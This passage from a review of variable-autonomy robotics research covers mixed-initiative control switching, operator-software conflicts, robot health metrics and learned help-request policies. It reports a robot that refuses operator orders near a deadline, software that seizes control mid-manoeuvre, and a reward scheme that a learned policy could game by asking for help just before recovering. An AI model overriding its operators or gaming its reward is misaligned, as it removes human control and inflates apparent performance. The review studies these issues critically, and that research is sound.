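Fuzzy logic changes very little for a robot that has stopped, although Chiou and colleagues expected it to make the switching smoother. Under the published definitions, "large" outweighs "medium" once the average passes about 0.074, and an idle robot reaches that after 22 updates instead of 20. The exception for reversing probably did more than fuzzy logic to make the software less intrusive.

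The design also assumes that the operator is willing to accept or give up control when the software switches, and that whoever receives control can fix the problem. The second assumption matters because the software measures the robot's progress but doesn't diagnose why progress is poor. It can give control of a failing robot to an operator who is busy with something else.

### The simulated maze

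Chiou and colleagues tested the switcher in the same maze as before, with the same zones of laser noise and card puzzles. Each of the 16 returning participants did one run under mixed-initiative control and one under robot-initiative control, in which only the software could switch modes. When the software switched, it sounded an alarm like an aircraft's engine-failure warning, announced the new mode in synthetic speech and showed a notice on the screen.

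The researchers compared these runs with the human-initiative runs that the same 16 people had done about seven months earlier.

| Average per run | Human-initiative (earlier) | Mixed-initiative | Robot-initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time (seconds) | 418.5 | 374.2 | 392.3 |
| Collisions | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Time for one set of cards (seconds) | 40.0 | 34.5 | 33.2 |
| Perceived workload (NASA-TLX) | 43.6 | 33.2 | 28.9 |
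| Changes of mode | 10.4 | 13.6 | 3.1 |

Mixed-initiative runs were 10.6% faster than human-initiative runs, and robot-initiative runs were 6.3% faster. Both differences were significant, but the differences in collisions were not. People also finished the cards sooner and found the work easier when the software could switch.

The robot-initiative result seems impressive at first. The software made about three switches per run, close to the four that the noisy zone required, and avoided the constant switching of the pilot version.

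But the human-initiative runs always came first. By the time participants tried the new software, they had already driven this maze three times, once in each of the original modes, and had done the training twice. They could have become better at steering, choosing destinations on the map and solving the card puzzles. Chiou and colleagues rightly argue that practice at switching can't explain the robot-initiative result, because people weren't allowed to switch in those runs, but practice at these other skills still could. In both new conditions, participants did the card puzzles about as fast as they did with no robot to look after (34 seconds).

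It is also hard to credit the software with the whole gain, because it made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in the mixed-initiative runs, and people made the rest. Each software switch would have had to save 34 seconds to account for the full 44. That is possible, since a robot left idle during a set of cards would waste about that long, but these operators already knew how to put the robot in autonomy before the cards began.

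The software may also have helped without intervening. Most participants said they trusted it to get a neglected robot moving, and one said that "at least it will do something meaningful". People who worry less about the robot may concentrate better on the cards. The experiment can't separate the effect of this reassurance from the effect of practice.

One comparison in the maze experiment was fair, the one between mixed-initiative and robot-initiative runs. The researchers counterbalanced their order, so practice should have affected both equally. The mixed-initiative runs were 18 seconds faster, and the only difference was that the operator could also switch control. The experiment is therefore better evidence for adding a person's switching to the software's than for adding the software's to a person's.

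In both new conditions, people who kept the robot in autonomy for longer tended to have worse driving scores (r = 0.627 under mixed-initiative control and 0.528 under robot-initiative control). There was almost no such link in the earlier human-initiative runs. Practised drivers may have become faster than the robot and gained from using the joystick more, or weaker drivers may have relied on the robot more.

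### What happened when practice was equal

The same researchers tested the effect of practice in *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, first presented in 2019. They split 20 people into two groups, and everyone drove the same simulated course five times. One group used human-initiative control and the other used mixed-initiative control. Laser noise and card puzzles each appeared once per run for 30 seconds, at unpredictable moments so that participants could not learn where to expect them.

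Both groups improved by about 10 seconds between the first run and the fifth, from 290.8 to 280.1 seconds in the human-initiative group and from 291.5 to 281.6 in the mixed-initiative group. An experienced member of the research team took 273 and 272 seconds, so the participants probably still had room to improve after more than an hour.

On the fifth run, the two groups' average times differed by only 1.5 seconds. Times varied little within each group, so the comparison is more precise than in most experiments this small. The published averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval from a 4-second advantage for the mixed-initiative group to a 7-second disadvantage, so a benefit close to the 44 seconds seen in the maze is very unlikely on this course.

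The researchers concluded that practice partly explained the earlier advantage, but it is hard to say how much. A 10-second improvement was about 3.5% of the time on this course. The same percentage in the maze would be 15 seconds, or a third of the gain. But practice could have helped more in the maze, because the noise and the puzzles had fixed lengths on this course, which left less time to save.

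The switcher rarely acted, so the result doesn't show that such a system is useless. It made an average of 1.3 switches in the first run and 0.6 in the fifth, and none for the experienced operator. Trained people who were paying attention rarely let performance drop for long enough to trigger it. The study therefore compared two conditions in which operators made all or nearly all of the switches themselves.

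The mixed-initiative group did improve on the puzzles, from 6.6 correct answers in 30 seconds before the driving began to 8.5 during the fifth run. The other group's improvement, from 9.0 to 9.4, was not significant. The researchers suggest that people were learning to rely on the software, but practice is a simpler explanation. At best, the software could remove the distraction of the robot, so it can't explain why people did better while driving than they had with nothing else to do. This group also started from a lower score, so it had more room to improve.

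The stronger argument for a switcher is that it could act when the operator can't, for example because the radio link has failed or the person has collapsed. A robot under joystick control could then finish the task or drive back to base by itself. None of these experiments tested this. It would also help only when control passes from the operator to the robot. The robot that stayed stuck out of radio range in the 2021 Subterranean Challenge final was already running by itself, so switching control to an operator who couldn't reach it would not have helped.

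### The real building

Chiou and colleagues next ran an experiment with a real wheeled robot on one floor of a university building. Twelve people, eight of them from the previous experiment, searched three areas for victims and hazards. A toy meerkat represented a living victim, a teddy bear represented a dead one, and printed signs marked radiation, fire and biological hazards. After each area, the operator had to sketch on a paper floor plan what they had found and how the robot had got there.

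The difficulties were more natural than those in the maze. A box that was not on the robot's map narrowed the doorway of one office. Shiny surfaces disturbed the laser, and a weak wireless signal in one office delayed both commands and video. Each participant did one run by teleoperation, one under human-initiative control and one under mixed-initiative control, and the researchers rotated the order.

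| Average per run | Teleoperation | Human-initiative | Mixed-initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time (seconds) | 366.3 | 327.9 | 349.5 |
| Collisions | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Time spent sketching (seconds) | 60.3 | 54.0 | 54.8 |
| Perceived workload (NASA-TLX) | 38.9 | 25.9 | 29.9 |
| Changes of mode | none | 9.1 | 15.1 |

Letting the operator switch modes saved 38 seconds (10.5%) compared with teleoperation, a significant difference. The mixed-initiative average fell between the other two and did not differ significantly from either. Sketching speed and accuracy did not differ significantly between conditions.

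Human-initiative and mixed-initiative control may still have differed. People took 22 seconds longer on average when the software could also switch, and an experiment with 12 participants can easily miss a difference of that size. But the large gain seen in the maze disappeared in this experiment, where practice was balanced, and the result more or less rules out a gain that large.

The software also switched much more often, at 3.4 times per run. People whose runs had more software switches tended to take longer (r = 0.681). Chiou and colleagues suggest that the switches may have slowed people down, or that the software may have switched more often for people who were already struggling. A third possibility is that longer runs gave the software more time to switch. Counting switches per minute would account for run length, and looking at what the robot did just before each switch would help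 separate the other two explanations.

### Conflict for control

Chiou and colleagues attribute the weaker result to conflict for control, in which the operator and the software keep reversing each other's changes of mode. Operators had instructions to stop in the middle of each area, where they could see both the victim and the sign, but some drove closer to read the letters on a hazard sign or see it in better light.

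The software still had the middle of the room as its goal. As the operator slowed and turned towards the sign, the robot fell behind the expert's ideal speed, the average error grew, and the software switched to autonomy. The operator hadn't finished reading, so they pressed the button and took the joystick back. After each switch, the software reset its average and waited a couple of seconds before it could act again, and then the error built up as before.

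The doorway with the box caused the same trouble for a different reason. The expert planned its route on a map that didn't include the box, so its ideal speed assumed a clear doorway. The software therefore mistook an operator's careful driving past the box for poor performance. It then switched control to the autonomous mode, which was itself likely to slow to a crawl or get stuck in such a tight gap.

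The switch counts fit this account. Subtracting the software's 3.4 switches from the mixed-initiative total leaves about 11.7 made by people, compared with 9.1 when they had sole control. If people would otherwise have switched equally often in both conditions, the extra 2.6 were probably reversals of the software's switches, or about three of every four it made. This is a rough estimate. The true figure would require a log of which switches the operator undid and how soon.

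Many participants said they generally trusted the software because some of its switches made sense, but they felt less free to drive as they wanted and sometimes found it intrusive. Others thought it unnecessary because switching control themselves was easy enough.

The maze did not produce the same conflict because it had a single route and driving along it was the whole job, so the operator's and the software's goals nearly always matched. In the building, the operator's aim was to gather information, and sometimes the best way to do that was to leave the planned path. More realistic missions would probably produce more of these conflicts.

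A longer pause after each switch would reduce the fighting over control, but it would also delay help in a real emergency. A more selective rule might work better. If the operator reverses a switch within a few seconds, the software could keep the operator's chosen mode until the operator sets a new goal or lets go of the joystick. The published rules use only the error and the robot's speed, so the operator's last reversal has no effect on the next decision.

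### Taking account of the operator

A stationary robot may need help because its operator is busy, or it may need none because the operator is looking at something. Later versions of the switcher therefore try to measure what the operator is doing.

Petousakis, Chiou and colleagues (2021), in *Human operator cognitive availability aware Mixed-Initiative control*, added an ordinary webcam to estimate which way the operator's head was turned. When the operator looked away from the control screen, the robot stayed in autonomy or switched to it. Unlike the 2016 maze, their test included laser noise while the operator was doing the puzzles. The older switcher would respond by giving control to the operator, who was already occupied, and some participants found this frustrating.

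Only eight people took part, and none of the differences between the two versions was significant, but the averages mostly favored the new one. With it, people gave 8.5 correct answers instead of 7.6, rated their workload at 30.4 instead of 34.9, and saw slightly fewer mode changes. Driving times were almost identical, at 243.5 and 242 seconds.

If the laser is noisy and the operator is busy, keeping the robot in autonomy means it drives unsupervised on bad sensor readings. That is usually better than standing still in a simulator, but stopping and waiting might be safer near a drop or a radioactive source. Head direction is also only a rough sign of attention, because a person can face the screen while listening to a team leader on the radio.

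Estimating where the operator wants to go would address the hazard-sign problem more directly. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022) describes a switcher that uses both the operator's availability and an estimate of their intent. In a simulated test, this switcher led to fewer conflicts and collisions than the older one.

This suggests that conflict for control can be reduced, and fewer collisions would make that worthwhile even if it saved no time. But the comparison was with the older switcher, so it doesn't show whether the improved version beats an operator who switches alone. Human-initiative control has no such conflicts, so the improved switcher could still have more even after a large reduction.

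### Measuring the robot's health

Speed towards a goal is only one sign of trouble. Ramesh, Stolkin and Chiou (2022), in *Robot Vitals and Robot Health*, proposed combining several, as hospitals do when they turn a patient's pulse, temperature and other vital signs into a score. They used five signals:

- how fast the robot is approaching its goal;
- sudden jolts that could tip it over;
- a growing gap between different estimates of its position, which can mean that the wheels are spinning while the robot is stuck;
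- a speed that stays near zero or goes above the normal maximum;
- noise in the laser readings.

A formula turns each signal into a probability that the robot is "suffering", meaning it is likely to perform badly or break down. For speed, the probability is about 10% after one second at a standstill, 50% after two and a half seconds and 90% after four. For the gap in position estimates, it rises by 20 percentage points for each second the gap keeps changing, reaching 100% after five. The software then combines the five probabilities, weighted equally, into a single measure of the robot's health.

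The separate signals could help diagnose why performance is falling, which the expert-guided switcher can't do. The cause matters because a driver who steers by camera can get around laser noise, as people did in the maze, but may do no better than the robot if the wheels have no grip. Experiments in simulation and on a real robot suggested that the combined measure can track falling performance as it happens.

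However, the numbers are specific to the robot. The researchers set them from preliminary tests and earlier work, mostly with one four-wheeled model, and a lighter robot might tip over after a much smaller jolt. They also tested the measure only on a robot that was driving itself. Under joystick control, it would have the same problem as before. If an operator stopped for four seconds to read a sign, the speed signal would indicate a 90% probability of suffering, even though nothing was wrong.

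In *Experimental Evaluation of Model Predictive Mixed-Initiative Variable Autonomy Systems*, Ramesh, Braun and colleagues (2023) used robot health to switch control before problems began. Their software divided the planned route into stretches by conditions such as clear floor, rough ground or laser noise. For each stretch, it looked up the average health of a robot in similar conditions under each control mode, and chose the mode with the better average. For example, if robots had stayed healthier under joystick control in laser noise, it switched control to the operator as the robot reached the noisy stretch.

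Fourteen people provided usable data after trying both this system and the older expert-guided switcher, in balanced order. They had fewer conflicts and a better experience with the predictive version, but the time taken didn't differ significantly. This result makes sense, because switching at the edge of a difficult stretch is probably less annoying than switching in the middle of a manoeuvre.

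But the researchers had programmed the predictive software with where each stretch began and which kind of trouble it contained, information it wouldn't have in a real mission. The older switcher had to react to the robot's performance. Recognizing rough ground or a coming patch of laser noise from the robot's own sensors is much harder, and the researchers left that for later work.

Their count of conflicts may also have missed slower disagreements that participants forgot to mention. Participants said "conflict" aloud when they disagreed with a switch, and the experimenter also counted any switch they reversed within two seconds. But in the real building, Chiou and colleagues had concluded that conflicts played out over several seconds, because a pause of a couple of seconds hadn't prevented them.

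### Who should give way?

Better information would not resolve every disagreement between operator and software, because there can be good reasons for either to have control. Under mixed-initiative control in the maze and the building, either could override the other immediately. Chiou and colleagues suggest negotiation instead. An operator could refuse to give up control mid-manoeuvre, and the software could insist on a switch in a critical situation. The software could also give its reason for switching, which might make a sensible switch easier to accept. Rothfuß, Chiou and colleagues (2022) developed this idea further in *A Negotiation-Theoretic Framework for Control Authority Transfer in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*.

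A simpler arrangement gives the person a limited time to decide. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) describes plans in which control passes along a fixed sequence until someone makes the decision. In the plan written H(5)A, the software agent (A) first gives the decision to the human (H) for up to five units of time. If the human hasn't decided by then, the agent does. Such a plan would suit the idle robot in the maze, because the robot would start driving even if a busy operator ignored the request.

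Waiting for an answer wastes time whenever the software was right to switch. Suppose, using invented figures, that the wait takes 5 seconds, undoing an unwanted switch takes the operator 10 seconds, and refusing a request takes almost no time. If the operator would reject a share q of the switches, waiting loses 5(1 − q) seconds on average and switching at once loses 10q. Waiting is better when q is more than one third. If operators in the real building did reject about three-quarters of the software's switches, a short wait would have been well worth it there. It might not have been in the maze, where the software was usually right.

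The right arrangement may therefore depend on the situation. *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) proposes a decision-theoretic framework that accounts for how, when and under what conditions the operator intervenes, instead of assuming a single level of autonomy.

People will sometimes accept a robot that refuses to give way at all. Schermerhorn and Scheutz (2009), in *Dynamic Robot Autonomy*, had ten students work with a simulated robot on an imaginary planet. Each student measured rocks by finding boxes and solving the multiplication problems inside them, and directed the robot by voice to a place where it could send the results to a spacecraft. Each run lasted four minutes, and the mission failed if the robot didn't send the data in time.

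In half the runs, the robot only followed orders. In the other half, it ranked its goals by importance multiplied by urgency, which grew as the deadline approached. After 150 seconds, finding a good transmission point outranked obeying the student, and after 195 seconds the robot would start the transmission itself. If an order conflicted with this, the robot refused and explained why, for example by saying that it was still looking for a place to transmit.

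When the robot took the initiative, students got their data out in an average of 2.6 of three runs, compared with 0.8 when it only followed orders. They also gave fewer commands (54.4 against 79.9). They completed the same number of measurements either way (6.4) and got slightly more right when the robot took the initiative, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

Nine of the ten students gave at least one order that the robot refused. Yet the students rated the two robots almost equally on whether each had seemed to disobey, and found the one that refused orders significantly more helpful. They also tended to rate it as more cooperative and less annoying.

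People tolerated these refusals but objected to the switches in the university building. The explanations may have helped, but it probably mattered more that this robot was right. The deadline was fixed, the robot and the student shared the goal of sending the data, and only the robot could measure the signal. The student was also busy with arithmetic and had little reason to want the controls back. In the building, the software was acting on a goal the operator had already abandoned.

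The students never worked with a robot that made bad decisions on its own. Schermerhorn and Scheutz planned a further experiment in which the robot's independent decisions would harm the mission, to see how much people's acceptance depended on the robot being right.

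## Does it help if the robot asks for help?

A robot that asks for help can improve the team's results if its software picks good moments to ask. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* describes a trial in which 20 people supervised a Spot robot. With alerts from trained software, the robot explored 19% more ground than with no alerts, and people rated the work as easier. Alerts from a simple rule added only about 5%. But most participants were novices. The trained software also sent fewer alerts than the simple rule, so it is hard to tell how much its timing mattered.

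A request for help, unlike an automatic switch, leaves the decision to the operator. When the software that Chiou and colleagues tested mistook an operator reading a hazard sign for a failing robot, it took control away and the operator had to take it back. A mistaken request would have required little more than a glance. But a request achieves nothing unless somebody responds. A study could fairly easily compare the two directly by having the same software sound an alert in one condition and switch control in the other.

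### Suggestions and health bars

Baker and Yanco (2004), in *Autonomy mode suggestions for improving human-robot interaction*, reported that operators rarely changed modes, even when doing so would have improved their performance. They proposed that a search-and-rescue robot should suggest the change. People in the Birmingham maze switched about ten times per run without prompting, but they had practised in every mode and knew where the trouble was. Suggestions probably matter more for people without that preparation.

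A robot can also display its condition and let the operator judge whether it needs help. Ramesh, Englund and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Health Indicator*, added a colored bar to the control screen, like the health bar in a video game, that turned from green to amber to red as a combined measure of robot health fell. In a pilot with eight people, operators drove manually for 65% of the time that the robot was unhealthy, compared with 45% without the bar. They did not finish sooner with the bar, and their accuracy on a puzzle task fell from 95% to 90%.

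Accuracy was probably lower because the bar gave people one more thing to watch. One participant also found amber confusing because it didn't indicate what to do. But the runs with and without the bar took place in different arenas, which may explain some of these differences.

### Why simple alerts go wrong

An alert saves the operator from watching a display, but something has to trigger it. Jiang, Paris, Kulić and Tian, who also worked on the tunnel experiment, compared their trained software with two fixed rules. One sends an alert when the robot has moved less than 0.04 metres for more than 12 seconds, and the other when the explored area hasn't grown for 10 seconds. The researchers tuned these limits on practice runs, so the rules are a reasonably fair version of the simple approach.

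Rules like these detect that progress has stopped, but not whether help would restart it. A robot leaving a long dead end has to drive back over ground it has already mapped. At half a metre per second it covers 5 metres in 10 seconds, so any longer trip back triggers an alert even though the robot is doing the right thing. A robot that has been still for 12 seconds may be about to free itself. If a motor has failed, sending the robot a waypoint won't get it moving.

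### Learning when to ask

The researchers instead trained the software with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which choices earn the most reward over time. They used the offline kind, which learns from recorded missions, so the software didn't have to interrupt real operators during training. The recordings came from 134 simulator runs, including the interventions of the 27 people in the tunnel experiment, and the researchers added artificial variations.

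At each moment, the software receives the robot's recent speed, change of position and explored area, the time since the last alert, and maps of nearby obstacles. This history allows it to distinguish a robot that is slowing to a halt from one that is starting to recover.

The software uses these inputs to predict how much progress the robot will make if left alone and how much will follow if a person helps, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned to make the first prediction from parts of the recordings when the robot wasn't following a person's waypoint, and the second from how much the explored area grew after past interventions.

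Neither prediction triggers an alert directly. They are extra exercises that train the part of the network on which the alert decision also depends. To make that decision, the software estimates the total future reward from asking and from carrying on, and picks the higher. The rewards are:

- 1 point for each step in which the explored area grows, and −1 for each step in which it doesn't;
- 6 to 11 points for an alert that leads to help and then to progress;
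- −1 for an alert that leads to help but no progress;
- for an alert that nobody answers, −1 if the robot makes progress anyway and 1 if it stays stuck.

The reward for successful help is 1 + 10 / (1 + e^(−a)), where a is the area gained in square metres. A gain of 3 square metres earns 10.5 points and a gain of 0.1 earns 6.2, so help that adds almost no area still earns more than half the maximum.

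A bigger problem is that the formula counts all the progress that follows an intervention, including progress the robot would have made alone. Software trained this way could score highly by asking for help just as the robot was about to free itself. It doesn't seem to have done this much. In the Spot trial, its alerts clustered at moments when it predicted little progress without help, and at those moments it asked more often when it predicted that help would work.

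Software that learns from recordings may also overrate choices that rarely appear in them. The researchers used conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of such choices.

They then ran 100 simulated missions on new maps. Simulated users, modelled on the waypoints of novices and experts in the tunnel experiment, responded to the alerts.

| Average area explored (square metres) | Expert-like users | Novice-like users |
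|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 199.0 | 189.7 |
| Simple rule based on the two predictions | 218.6 | 205.4 |
| Reinforcement learning without the predictions | 220.2 | 198.6 |
| Full system | 232.0 | 217.0 |

Under the simple rule in the second row, the robot asks for help when its predicted progress is below 0.2 without help and above 0.2 with it. This rule achieves nearly 60% of the full system's gain over the fixed rules, so a team that can't train a full alert policy could still get much of the benefit by using good predictions with this rule.

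With novice-like users, adding only a prediction of the robot's progress without help to reinforcement learning reached 215.9 square metres, almost as much as the full system. Adding only a prediction of whether help would work reached 203.8 square metres. Knowing whether the robot needed help seems to have mattered more than knowing whether help would work, which is a little surprising because novices' help is less reliable.

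### The same moment with and without help

A simulator can approximate what the robot would have done without an intervention. The researchers randomly selected 40 robot states and ran the simulation forward from each one twice, once with an intervention and once without. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with an intervention (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0).

This is unusually direct evidence that human intervention improves on the robot's own recovery. The Brisbane missions compared whole runs, which could differ for many reasons, and the tunnel experiment seems to have had only one unaided run per map. Here, each intervention had its own comparison from nearly the same starting point. The researchers call the analysis "approximate" because the starting conditions did not match perfectly. The interval implies that the benefit had a standard deviation of about 4 square metres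 across the 40 states, so help probably improved the result in nearly all of them.

The paper describes the states only as randomly selected, so some may have been moments when the robot was working normally. If so, the benefit at real failures is probably larger than 7.7, because help makes less difference when the robot is working. The result also applies to waypoints, not joystick control. Part of the gain might disappear over a longer mission, since a robot left alone could cover some of the same ground later.

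The main limitation is that the simulated users responded immediately. Suppose a stuck robot would free itself in 20 seconds, or in 5 once it receives a waypoint. An immediate response saves 15 seconds, one after 10 seconds saves 5, and one after 15 seconds saves nothing. Real operators may be busy, need time to work out what is wrong, or ignore the alert. The 7.7 square metres is therefore closer to what prompt help can achieve than to what help from real operators is likely to achieve.

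### The trial with a Spot robot

The trial with real people tested alerts under more realistic conditions. Each of the 20 participants supervised a Spot exploring an outdoor course in three 10-minute sessions. One session had no alerts, one used the fixed rules and one used the trained software, in random order. Participants could place waypoints in all three sessions, and throughout, they also had to accept or reject each report of an object the robot had found.

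| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rules | Trained software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | n/a | 47% | 63% |
| Time from alert to recovery (seconds) | n/a | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Perceived workload (NASA-TLX) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The trained software did significantly better than both alternatives on both area and workload. The difference in recovery time narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056), and trust did not differ significantly. Because the order was random, practice is an unlikely explanation for these results, unlike in the first maze experiment with automatic switching.

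Participants said alerts were most useful when they were busy with the objects. One wrote that it was "great to have assistance while I was verifying objects". That fits the workload scores, since someone who expects an alert can look away from the robot. But the paper's measures don't include how quickly or accurately people checked the objects, so we can't tell whether they also did that job better.

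Participants rated the two kinds of alert as almost equally useful (5.2 and 5.3), even though the robot explored 14% more ground with the trained software. They may have had no way to notice the difference, because an operator who responds to an alert never sees what would have happened without it. The fixed rules scored slightly higher on trust, and the researchers suggest that this difference, if real, came from alerts that matched obvious signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping.

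The study had few participants, and most were novices. The paper's claim that the software helps novices without making experts worse depends on simulated experts. Real experts might gain less because they already know when the robot needs help, or more because they make better use of each alert.

### Better alerts or just fewer?

It isn't clear why the trained software did better. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 8 successful and 9 unsuccessful alerts per session under the fixed rules, and 7 successful and 4 unsuccessful under the trained software. So the trained software didn't produce more rescues. It may have sent alerts at more valuable moments, or people may have done better because fewer useless alerts tempted them to redirect a robot that was working.

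The success rate also favors whichever system sends fewer alerts, because an alert counted as successful if help and progress followed before the next alert or the end of the session. At 17 alerts in 10 minutes, the average gap is 35 seconds. The trained software sent 10.7, an average gap of 56 seconds, which left more time for help and progress after each alert.

Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, simulated a hospital in which delivery robots need staff to load, receive and sometimes clean them, so every robot delivery is also a request for help. Software that predicted how this would occupy staff reduced urgency-weighted delays by 0.163 minutes per request compared with software that ignored it. But it also sent out fewer robots. When the researchers made both versions send the same number, the advantage was 0.090 minutes, so a little over half of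 the original reduction came from choosing better deliveries rather than from sending fewer robots.

The same method would work for alerts. The researchers could lengthen the time limits in the fixed rules until the rules produced about 11 alerts per session, then rerun the trial. If the trained software still did better, the timing of its alerts would explain the advantage. If it didn't, a team could get the same benefit by changing the two time limits.

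The Spot trial also had a person supervising in every condition, so it measured the value of alerts rather than of help. The trash-collection experiment by Hasegawa and colleagues included a condition with no human help and one in which operators could step in only when the robots asked. Across 12 participants, the robots collected none of the six items when working alone, an average of 1.6 with help on request, and an average of 2.7 when people controlled them throughout.

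All participants did the full-control run first, so practice may have improved their results in the runs where the robots asked for help. Practice can't explain the zero result, because nobody was operating the robots then. Overall workload didn't differ significantly between the three conditions (p = 0.064).

### Is the person free to help?

How people respond to a robot's request for help can depend on its timing. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) describes an experiment in which interruptions in the middle of a computer task made people slower, more anxious and more prone to error than interruptions at natural breaks. Questions can also affect how people see the robot. *TanCRAFT* (2026) cites work by Mannem and colleagues in which a robot's questions made it seem less helpful, even though performance hardly changed.

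One solution is for the robot to consider the person's workload before asking. Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024), in *To Ask or Not To Ask*, did this for a robot that picks up food for people who can't feed themselves. The software compares a pessimistic estimate for the action it rates highest with an optimistic estimate for its second choice. If the second choice could turn out much better, the robot has a lot to gain from asking. It asks when this possible gain exceeds the question's predicted workload multiplied by a scaling factor.

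For example, suppose the software estimates that its first choice will succeed 60% of the time and its second 50%, and each estimate could be off by 20 points. The second choice could succeed as often as 70% of the time and the first as rarely as 40%, so the possible gain is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. The robot would ask for help if the scaled workload were 0.2 and try by itself if it were 0.4.

In a trial with 19 people, a robot that sometimes asked for help had 26% higher success than one that never asked, and workload rose 47% less than with one that always asked. The first robot asked mostly about banana, which is soft and hard to pick up, and handled carrot and cantaloupe alone.

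But a robot that asks fewer questions can also be less helpful. In simulation, the robot asked for help with 33% of foods when its workload model was based on people with mobility limitations and therapists imitating them, and with 87% when the model was based on other people. Its average success score was 0.34 with the first model and 0.67 with the second, compared with 0.29 for a robot that never asked. Yet the one participant with a severe mobility limitation in the real trial found that answering the questions took little work, perhaps because this person often asks for help in daily life. It would probably be better to let people choose how often the robot asks.

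A robot that can ask several people for help also has to choose between them. In *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021) studied this choice in a virtual office, where a lost robot asked passers-by to lead it to a room. Their software estimated how busy each person was and learned how willing they were to help. On average, the robot asked 7.8 times in 20 encounters and got help 3.8 times. A version that ignored how busy people were asked 10.4 times and got help 3.5 times.

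Frequent requests made people less likely to help when they were busy, but had no noticeable effect when they were free. The researchers also warn that a robot that learns who is helpful may keep burdening the same people, who may disproportionately be women.

Software that considers only the task can ask for help at particularly bad times. In Siwek and Świetlicka's hospital simulation, no porter was free at the start of 46% of the robot deliveries chosen by the staff-aware software, compared with 18% of those chosen at random. A rule that sent a robot only when idle staff could help it halved the calls for help and reduced delays further, mostly because it used fewer robots. Average delays were still shortest when people carried everything.

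It makes sense for a search robot with a single operator to wait for a quiet moment to ask for help if it is stuck, but it should interrupt at once if it is sliding down a slope.

### What should the robot ask for?

Failures are harder to detect in robot arms than in mobile robots, because an arm can keep moving while its grasp slowly goes wrong. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) looked for warning signs in the uncertainty of the arm's controller, a model that turns camera images and plain-language instructions into movements. They trained one detector on recordings in which an expert had marked every step where the robot needed help. On new recordings from the same tasks, it classified 89% of steps correctly, compared with about 50% for fixed limits on uncertainty.

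A second detector was trained only on whether each attempt had succeeded, which is much easier to record. In failed attempts, it first asked for help at step 7.9 on average, compared with step 5.6 for the detector trained on marked steps. But it raised only 0.12 false alarms per successful attempt, compared with 0.71. The earlier warning is worth the extra interruptions if a failure could break something, but probably not if the robot can just try again. Neither detector accounts for whether the person could do any better.

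Sometimes the robot needs only a short answer, and nobody has to take control. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, had software predict the outcomes of several possible movements and describe each in words. A vision-language model, which can interpret images and text, then selected the outcomes that matched the instruction, or "none of the above". If one matched, the robot acted. If several did, it asked a question, such as whether the person wanted the block on the left or the right. If none did, it asked the person to correct its movements.

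Language models are often overconfident, so the researchers used past examples to calibrate the confidence threshold for ruling out an option. In ambiguous situations, calibration improved results by 30%.

The wording of a request matters too. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) describes a method by Tellex and colleagues that chooses the words most likely to lead the person to the right action, for example by giving a longer description when a short one could fit several objects. A clear request can still get the wrong kind of help. In the trash-collection experiment, the robots asked operators to grasp an object, and operators sometimes typed instructions instead of taking over the arm. The researchers think these instructions didn't convey clearly enough what the operators wanted, which may partly explain why the team did worse on the hard items.

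## What does standing ready to take over cost the operator?

Standing ready to take over uses an operator's attention even when the robot never fails, and it doesn't guarantee a fast response when the robot does fail. In one driving simulator, people took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to take back control of a car. A stuck ground robot can usually wait that long, but the delays grow quickly when one person looks after several robots that need help at the same time.

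### From noticing to handing back

During a takeover, the operator has to notice the failure, work out what the robot is doing and why (rebuilding situation awareness), act, and then hand control back. Each stage takes time and can go wrong.

Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation*, studied the early stages by having students each supervise five simulated drones. The drones flew straight towards their targets, and the students had to steer them around 18 hazards, one of which jumped to a new place every four seconds. A flashing cue marked a hazard that a drone was about to hit. Some students never looked at the cue, some looked too late, and others looked in time but dealt with something else first and didn't get back to the drone. Early cues led to more errors of this last kind, in memory and planning, while late cues led to more errors of perception.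 An operator with several vehicles can therefore notice a problem promptly and still fail to fix it.

Acting takes longer if the operator has misjudged what went wrong. Handing control back is easy to overlook. The robot needs a valid goal and a good estimate of its own position to resume, and the operator should check that it is moving again before turning away. If the robot is still stopped, the operator may not notice for a while and will then have to work out the situation again.

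### Why reliable autonomy slows the response

Suppose a robot fails once an hour and its operator checks it every 10 seconds. The operator will find nothing wrong in 359 of the 360 checks. Most people would start checking less often, which is the usual form of complacency. If the operator checks once a minute instead, the average delay before noticing a failure rises from 5 seconds to 30. Checking less is partly sensible, because the operator has other work to do, but people seldom know how often a robot fails and can easily check too rarely.

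Long stretches without a failure also make it harder to rebuild situation awareness. An operator who has only been watching has to reconstruct from the screen where the robot has been and what it was trying to do, which an operator who had been steering would already know. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, note that long passive monitoring can cause fatigue, which lowers alertness and can turn into drowsiness.

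A more reliable robot can still be the better choice even if each failure takes longer to fix. Ten failures that take 20 seconds each add up to 200 seconds, while two that take 60 seconds each add up to 120. This reasoning works for a search robot, where the total time lost is what matters, but much less well for a car, where a single slow takeover can kill someone.

### Losing track of a partner that makes no mistakes

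*Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) tested whether autonomy can hurt a team even when the software never errs. Each of 24 participants worked with a software agent to collect colored blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. The partners couldn't see each other, and each could see only the blocks in its own room.

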